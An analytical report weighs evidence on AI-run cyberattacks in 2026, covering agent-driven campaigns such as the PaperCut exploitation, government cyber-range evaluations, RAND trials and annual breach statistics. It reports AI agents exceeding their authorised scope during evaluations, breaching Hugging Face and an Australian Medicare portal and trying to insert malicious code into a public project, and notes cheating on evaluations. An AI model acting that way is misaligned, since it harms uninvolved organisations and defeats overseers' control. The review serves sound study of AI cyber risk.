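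The six hours probably leave out some of the human work, because the playbooks that guided the agents already existed when the attacker set up the agents. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the playbooks, or how long they took to write. The attacker may have written many of the important decisions into them in advance. Playbooks can also be reused, so the average human work per campaign would fall with each reuse.

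Google didn't count this as a fully autonomous attack, presumably because a person had broken into the cloud systems and set up the agents. Google also described a suspected Chinese espionage group that tried to use its Gemini model to build an automated system for the early stages of intrusions. The group didn't finish the system, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved.

John Hultquist of Google's threat group expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". He bases this prediction on one fast case, but criminals have a clear incentive to act before defenders can respond. Google also suspects another Chinese-linked group of running freely downloadable models inside hacked cloud systems, where no AI company can monitor their use. If more attackers do this, investigators will have to rely more on victims' records and less on AI companies'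 reports.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut, which makes print management software, released emergency patches on 27 August 2026, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. The next day, CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), the daily summary of Austria's computer emergency team, relayed the company's warning that attackers were already exploiting a vulnerability in all versions of two of its products. The attacker GreyNoise describes started work on the PaperCut flaws four days after the patches came out, so the attacker's AI did not discover them.

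GreyNoise runs a worldwide network of honeypot sensors. It had been following one of the attacker's internet addresses since early July because of attacks on other companies' products. It believes that the attacker probably speaks Russian. Its timeline of the campaign includes these events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Attacker creates a workspace and downloads PaperCut's software from before and after the patch |
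| 31 August, 16:04 | Attacker receives a request for permission to continue |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 19:14 | Attacker excludes 28 countries from the target list |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of the first victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Agents launch the mass campaign |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

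The attacker ran hundreds of agents on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so OpenAI's account records would probably not have revealed the campaign. The agents compared the two versions of PaperCut's software, developed exploits, tested them in a laboratory network and compiled lists of targets. They broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Almost half of the servers were in education, probably because many schools and universities use PaperCut.

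GreyNoise reports that the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds on the morning of 1 September. That speed is not GreyNoise's best evidence of what AI contributed, because an ordinary program with a working exploit can attack many servers at once, and the agents had built such a program the day before. The attacker also went from an empty workspace to a break-in at a real organisation in under four hours, which is more remarkable. At an American high school, the attacker went from entry to full control of the network in seven minutes.

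Most intrusions were shallow. The attacker took login details from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. That total may be 13, because GreyNoise's timeline puts the first of these takeovers in Australia, but its table of victims by country shows none there.

The low number doesn't necessarily mean the agents failed everywhere else. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days between entry and full control to the attacker's inaction, which suggests that someone had to decide which victims to pursue. In at least one case, a web firewall stopped the attack.

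The attacker chose to attack PaperCut and used a list from earlier campaigns to decide which countries to avoid. The agents asked for permission to continue, so they did not have complete freedom, at least at first. Work on the attack program began about five minutes later, so the attacker presumably agreed. GreyNoise's timeline lists nothing between 21:00 on 31 August and 07:00 the next morning. That is midnight to 10:00 in Moscow, when a person might well be asleep, but GreyNoise doesn't say where the attacker lives and may have left out minor events.

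By GreyNoise's figures, 20 of the 440 servers were in eight countries that the attacker had meant to avoid. Nine were in South Africa and one was in China. GreyNoise calls this an example of "Agents Gone Wild" but says it doesn't know the cause. Errors in the database that matched internet addresses to countries may explain it. The attacker had also tested exploits on servers in Africa before excluding any countries, which may account for some of the 20.

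Other investigators support GreyNoise's account. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, describes how its researchers traced one incident to the same internet address and found the attacker's files in an open directory. The files included target lists, attack tools and dated records of the project's progress. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, which the security company Hunt.io published in October, appears to cover the same campaign and describes written instructions for the agents. The evidence here is much firmer than in Sysdig's cases because investigators could compare what reached the victims with what the attacker had prepared.

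### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who chose the target | Human action that investigators saw | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's database case | Unknown | None directly, but there was a 48-minute break | Sure of an agent after entry |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown, perhaps whoever supplied the password | None | Sure of an agent, unsure about the payment address and the source of the password |
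| Google's six-hour case | Attacker chose the first victim, and the agents' scans found others | Breaking in and setting up the agents | Sure of the agents' role, less sure of the attacker's motive |
| PaperCut | Attacker chose the product and excluded countries, and scans found the victims | A request for the attacker's permission and gaps in following up | Sure of the agents' role, unsure why they attacked excluded countries |

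The attacks look most autonomous where investigators had the least access to the attacker's side. A PaperCut victim would have seen a very fast break-in, but not the request for permission or the list of excluded countries. An investigator with only that victim's records might have reported that nobody was directing the agents. Sysdig couldn't see the attacker's workspace in either of its cases, so seeing no human action is only weak evidence that there was none. Google's analysts could be surer about exploit_agent because they had the system itself.

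## What controlled tests show AI can do without help

In a controlled test, researchers know what they told the agent and whether anyone helped it, which investigators of real attacks often have to guess. They also record its failures, so they can calculate how often it succeeds without help. But they build or choose the target themselves, and an agent may do much worse against an organisation that defends itself.

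### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The simplest tests come from security competitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or computer. Anyone who produces the flag has presumably exploited the weakness, so a computer can mark the answers. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

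The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026 the average pass rate on expert-level tasks was 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length models could handle at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold increase per year. Three months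 earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase per year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They solved almost all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure their full ability. The exact rate of improvement is uncertain because only six tasks take eight hours or longer and AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the suite, but there is much less doubt that the models are improving.

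Puzzles leave out most of what protects a real organisation. The agent knows there is a weakness to find, nobody is watching for intruders, and a failed attempt has no consequences. A model may also get the flag in a way that doesn't demonstrate the intended skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a series of steps, such as finding a password on one machine and using it to enter another. Small error rates matter much more here than in a puzzle. If an agent completes each step with probability $p$ and can't try again, it completes 32 steps with probability $p^{32}$, which is about 19% when $p$ is 0.95 and about 72% when $p$ is 0.99. Real agents can try again, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice their mistakes and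 recover from them. The *International AI Safety Report* still considered this a weakness in February.

The AI Security Institute's cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a company's network. A person would need about 20 hours to complete them. GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same computing limit. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

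By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts, luck could explain the increase from the earlier version's three successes on The Last Ones to six. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement.

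In these tests the agent started with access to a small network. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. It therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" that an attacker has already entered.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. It published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), they also reviewed the network's design for security,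 as a careful company might.

| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
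| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

No person helped the agents in these runs, and no defenders responded to them. GPT-6 Astra was also meant to have 12 runs, but an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs are a small sample. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still complete all 12 about 5% of the time. Even a 78% success rate would be much better than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

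GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error made the test network easier to attack but not necessarily unrealistic, because real networks also contain accidental mistakes, which can help an intruder as much as a planted weakness.

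A bigger limitation is that the range had no security team. A company with staff watching for alerts might have cut the agent off long before the five hours were up. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, and some have nobody watching at all. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign took over an American high school's network in seven minutes. An undefended range may be a fair approximation of networks like that one.

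AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the models could do more in these tests than their public versions do. All three models came from OpenAI, and AISI plans to test other companies' models later.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard. The UK's NCSC responded to the result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The agency gave familiar practical advice, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches faster.

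### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their models

AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't fixed) in many well-protected systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

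Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. The figures come from OpenAI's card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success rate in those scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
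| Hardest of those attacks | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Short network attack tasks, average success | 94% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |

The first two rows describe the same ten scenarios, and which one matters more depends on the defender. GPT-6 Astra eventually solved nine of the ten, which matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. The average of 59% is a better guide if the victim blocks the attacker after the first failed attempt.

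GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking into systems but hardly any better at evasion, which intruders need to get past defences. This fits Google's observation that unrestricted agents leave many traces. It also suggests that success on undefended ranges could rise much faster than success against organisations that monitor for attacks.

OpenAI also ran its own laboratory tests of the model on a widely used browser and an operating system. Company experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. The model had the software's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It developed a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours.

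The model took longer to exploit the browser, succeeding after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Under a strict definition of autonomy, that request was an important human intervention, because the first exploit might not have worked on a real user's computer.

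Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protections. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's experts and Irregular tested different systems under different conditions. Still, OpenAI's "Critical" rating depends on success against hardened systems, and the best evidence of such success came from OpenAI's own laboratory.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview come from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working exploits. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives three scores:

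| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 69% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% |

A model can score 69% without fully exploiting 69% of the flaws. In the version OpenAI describes, the test has 41 flaws, and a model can earn partial credit on each by reaching some of 16 stages. A model that fully exploited 28 flaws and made no progress on the other 13 would score 68%, while one that reached 11 stages on every flaw would score 69% without completing a single exploit.

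These scores also don't measure the ability to find vulnerabilities, because ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model could find zero-days with minimal human steering, but gives no success rate. Skill at finding vulnerabilities and skill at exploiting them can develop separately. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

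GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the benchmark from flaws published after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

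Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the company's strongest cyber models up to that point. They match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version.

### How much AI helps novices

These tests all measure what an agent can do alone. AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American research institution, to find out how much AI helps people with little or no hacking experience. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's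 GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

The participants had eight hours to try to complete three simulated attacks, each a chain of puzzles. Those with AI used it as a chatbot, asking for advice and then carrying out the steps themselves. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, the share of participants who finished was higher with AI than without it, by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The speed figures also cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

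AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused because of safeguards, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

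This is a striking change from chatbots that were among the best available in August 2025. Some of it came from better models and some from letting the AI execute the commands itself, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Letting the AI execute commands may help novices a great deal, because they can easily make mistakes when following advice they don't understand.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without expertise. That is plausible, but they ran the agents themselves instead of repeating the trial with novices, who might not notice that a process had got stuck or know how to fix it. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left, so some of the results may overstate what the agents can do.

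A competition run by the training company Hack The Box gives reason to doubt that AI always helps beginners most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less skilled teams did worse with AI. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

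Neither study included anyone trying to stop the attacks. Sperisen and colleagues argue that puzzles and undefended networks are becoming too easy to be informative, and that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Those defenders would probably use AI too.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

During 2026, several AI companies found that their agents had gone beyond their intended limits and entered real computer systems, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer.

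In the best-known case, agents from an OpenAI evaluation breached Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strictly and adding monitoring that can alert staff to stop an agent's work. The company writes in *Path to Astra* that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the breach.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The case did not begin as a hacking test, since *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task.

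Australia learned of the breach months later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He spoke about the breach at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. Emails and texts later showed that there were also delays and worries within the Australian government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

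AISI had its own incident, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

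AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Some instructions also wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI plans an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring.

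Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. Findings differ on whether newer models are less likely to behave this way. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

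### Capability and crime

In these incidents, agents got into real systems without a person choosing the victim or guiding the break-in, so their success isn't limited to networks built for controlled tests. But Martin reports that most of the methods were basic, so the incidents aren't evidence that agents can defeat strong defences. We also can't calculate a success rate from them, because companies disclose the systems that agents entered but not every system the agents tried to enter.

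The incidents are very weak evidence about criminals, because no criminal launched the agents, chose Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, or tried to profit from the data. Including them in a count of AI-run attacks would make crime look more automated than it is. AISI's ten runs out of 122 are not a basis for estimating how often attacks happen outside a laboratory, since all ten came from a single test with unusual settings, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

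The same caution applies to Zero Energy, because AISI chose the target and gave the agents their goal. In a real attack, a criminal would have had to do both. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes an earlier study by two security companies. It found that agents worked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clear target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. The models have improved a lot since then, but a test with one assigned network can't show whether they have overcome that weakness.

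Criminals may also lack access to the capabilities AISI measured. OpenAI and Anthropic put safeguards on the public versions of their strongest models, but AISI tested the models without those safeguards. Attackers can avoid them by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If the same delay applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open models would catch up with it between January and April 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its comparison doesn't establish whether open models will match the big jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

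For now, the best models can do more in tests than attackers are known to do with AI. The NCSC wrote in November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" in the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In OpenAI's laboratory, GPT-6 Astra had already found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses by early September.

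## What figures on many breaches show about frequency and speed

Individual cases and laboratory tests show that an AI agent can run an intrusion, but not how often attackers use one to do so. Measuring that requires a study of many breaches that were not selected for their use of AI. Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft each publish one every year.

### Three annual studies

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Attackers most often got in with an exploit (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%), in which the attacker talks an employee into granting access. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. These percentages cover only the cases in which Mandiant could work out how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

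Mandiant found attackers using AI for reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. One password-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files. But in *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher, the vice president in charge of Mandiant's consulting business, does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. He blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on "fundamental human and systemic failures" (Kutscher, 2026).

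This conflicts with Check Point's claim less than it seems to, because Kutscher is explaining why victims were vulnerable, not who or what attacked them.

Verizon pools anonymised data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance firms. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) describes more than 31,000 security incidents from its latest *Data Breach Investigations Report*. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. They used phishing in 16% and stolen login details in 13%.

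Verizon and Mandiant found nearly the same share for exploits, but they differ on how long exploits have led. In Verizon's data, exploits overtook stolen login details for the first time in 19 years. In Mandiant's, exploits came first for the sixth year in a row, so they led before attackers had chatbots or agents. Even Verizon's researchers think the rise is due more to organisations falling behind on patches than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

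Microsoft (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on the more than 165 trillion security signals the company processes each day. It is the only one of the three with intrusion data from 2026. One of its main findings is that attackers heavily exploit people to gain access, through phishing, impersonation and tricks that get users to run malicious commands themselves.

Microsoft also comes closest to saying how often these attacks happen. In a summary for heads of security, it reports that volumes of AI-orchestrated activity remain low, without giving a number, and that people still meaningfully direct complex intrusions in most of the real operations it observed. But its investigators have seen AI-orchestrated intrusions that share elements with JADEPUFFER, so Sysdig is no longer the only company to have observed attacks of that kind.

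| | Mandiant | Verizon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January to December 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Basis | Its own investigations | Over 22,000 breaches from many contributors | Signals from its products and services, and its own research |
| Leading way in | Exploits, 32% | Exploits, 31% | No single leader named among its main findings |
| View of AI | Did not directly cause the breaches of 2025 | Speeds up known techniques | AI-orchestrated attacks exist but are few |

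The periods these studies cover limit their use as evidence about Check Point's claim. Verizon's breach data end before the Mexican breach began, and Mandiant's end a few days after it began. Neither includes the FortiGate campaign, so both sets of breach figures describe the situation before the supposed change. Only Microsoft's period overlaps with most of the cases that Check Point cites, and it too ends before the PaperCut campaign and Google's discovery of exploit_agent.

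Microsoft's account of how attacks have developed also puts the change later than Check Point does. It says AI *assisted* in orchestrating the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. Full autonomy came next, in laboratories between April and June 2026, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company. Microsoft dates autonomous attacks in the real world to July 2026, the month of Check Point's report, and gives JADEPUFFER as the example.

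### Where Verizon's AI figures come from

According to Verizon's summary, the median attacker used AI for 15 documented techniques, and some used it for 40 or 50. Most of the malware that attackers developed with AI used well-known techniques, and a median of 55 existing malicious programs already did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

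*Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) explains that Verizon's AI figures come from 793 attackers who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and whose accounts Anthropic acted against. The figures therefore can't show how many of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's report involved AI, and they are not an independent check on Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic later extended the analysis to 832 accounts.

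Anthropic's headline result was a rise in the share of attackers rated at least medium risk. According to jcmunera, fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers were rated high or critical, which is at most seven people or groups. If both publications use the same ratings, nearly all of the increase consists of attackers moving from low to medium.

Verizon concludes that AI's main effect is "currently operational", meaning that it automates techniques that defenders already know how to detect. According to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026), Verizon added that this might already be out of date. Verizon's summary doesn't count AI-related breaches, so it gives no basis for the article's headline. Verizon also overstates the case when it ends its review of the year with the discovery of VoidLink, which it calls "a point of no return for automated threat development".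 VoidLink is a single piece of software. Judging by Verizon's figures, most AI-assisted malware seems to do what dozens of older programs already did.

### Familiar attacks made faster

THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes research that security companies released around the 2026 Black Hat, a conference held in the United States each August. Phishing, stolen login details, exposed services, faulty settings and weaknesses in purchased software were still the main dangers. One study found that attackers had misused accounts or access rights in 75% of completed investigations.

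Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an AI system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source software projects for two months. It confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, an average of 3.6 per project, with 99.4% of them previously unreported. About 40% were of high or critical severity. This was defensive research that involved no attacks, but attackers with a similar system could presumably find many of the same flaws.

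Several companies have also measured how quickly attackers move once inside a network. CrowdStrike, a large security company, tracks "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first entry and reaching another machine. For criminals in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to Digitalisation World's *AI arms race* (2026). Unit 42 found that the time attackers took to steal data fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) presents AI only as a possible contributor to that fall.

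One of the largest accelerations of recent years can be explained without AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to others, such as ransomware groups. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributes the change to closer cooperation between criminals. The first group used to offer the access for sale after the break-in, but now installs the second group's tools during it, which an ordinary script can do.

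In Mandiant's investigations, however, the median time attackers spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14. Spies and North Korean workers who had obtained jobs under false identities account for much of the rise, with a median of 122 days for each group. They aim to stay in the network, so AI gives them little reason to hurry.

### Growth figures

CrowdStrike is also the source of the most widely repeated growth figure, an 89% rise. News Times quotes its annual report as saying that "AI-enabled adversaries increased attacks by 89 per cent year-over-year" in 2025. Digitalisation World instead writes that these adversaries increased their *activity* by 89%. *CrowdStrike Says AI Has Become Both a Weapon and a Target* (2026), an August notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes the figure as a rise in "AI-enabled malicious activity".

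The first two versions count all attacks by certain attackers, while the third counts only attacks carried out with AI. Under the first two, an attacker who once used a chatbot to translate a phishing email could qualify as AI-enabled, and every attack they carried out by hand would then be included in the total.

The figure could also rise without any additional attacks, and CrowdStrike's wording doesn't rule this out. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and analysts know that five of them use AI. The analysts count 500 attacks by AI-enabled groups. If they learn the next year that four more use AI, they count 900, an increase of 80%, although each group attacked as often as before.

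A growth rate without a starting point also doesn't show how common something is. An 89% rise could take AI-enabled attacks from 100 to 189 or from 100,000 to 189,000. Check Point's *The Trends Defining Cyber Security in 2026* (2026) reports that organisations faced an average of 1,968 attack attempts a week in 2025, 18% more than the year before. That is more than 100,000 attempts per organisation in a year, nearly all of which must have failed. This count can't supply the missing starting point because Check Point doesn't separate the attempts that involved AI.

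Even if the two companies had counted the same thing, their figures wouldn't show what share of attacks came from AI-enabled groups, because the starting share is unknown. Attacks by these groups would have grown by 89% and all attacks by 18%, so the groups' share would be 1.6 times as large as before. That could mean a rise from 1% to 1.6%, or from 40% to 64%.

ThaiCERT relays another CrowdStrike figure, 2.5 AI-generated signals for every human-generated one, which counts signals rather than attacks. CrowdStrike's systems analyse more than 14 million alerts a day and report about 36,000 incidents to customers, roughly one for every 390 alerts. Companies' own AI agents presumably produce signals too, so the ratio may reflect how many businesses now use AI as much as what attackers do.

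### The counting problem

Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) draws on data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft and finds familiar causes rather than the "super attackers" many people feared. Checkmarx sells tools for finding flaws in software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Check Point does in the opposite one. Its description of the causes is fair, but breach statistics would look much the same if AI agents had carried out many of the intrusions, because an attack through a known vulnerability is counted as an exploited vulnerability even when an agent carries it out.

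Verizon sorts the actions and events behind breaches into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is specific to AI. An investigator would file a break-in by an AI agent under hacking, as they would the same break-in by a person, so the categories alone don't distinguish the two.

An investigator who did want to record AI would often have no evidence. VoidLink's finished code contained no sign of the AI that wrote it, and a victim's logs rarely settle whether a person, a script or an agent sent a command. Simple arithmetic shows how badly this can distort a count. Let $s$ be the true share of intrusions that an AI agent ran, $d$ the chance that investigators recognise such an intrusion, and $f$ the chance that they mistake an ordinary one for it. The share they report is then

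$$r = s\,d + (1 - s)\,f$$

If investigators never raise a false alarm ($f = 0$) and report that 1% of intrusions are AI-run, the true share is 2% if they recognise half the cases and 20% if they recognise one in 20. False alarms inflate the count, especially when real cases are rare. Suppose the true share is 1%, investigators recognise half of those cases, and they misjudge 2% of ordinary intrusions as AI-run, perhaps because a chatbot wrote the attacker's script. They would report about 2.5%, and four out of five of the intrusions they counted would be ordinary ones.

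Check Point's advice to assume by default that AI was involved amounts to setting both $d$ and $f$ to 1. The reported share is then always 100%, even if attackers stop using AI. As a precaution, the advice adds little work for defenders, who need the same patches and login checks whether the attacker is fast or slow.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes a similar assumption to Google's researchers, though its full headline adds "in some capacity". With that qualification, the claim is probably close to the truth, since attackers have as much use for a chatbot as anyone else. It is also compatible with Microsoft's finding that AI-orchestrated attacks are few. Nearly all attackers may use AI for something while very few let it run an intrusion, and a phrase like "AI-enabled" covers both.

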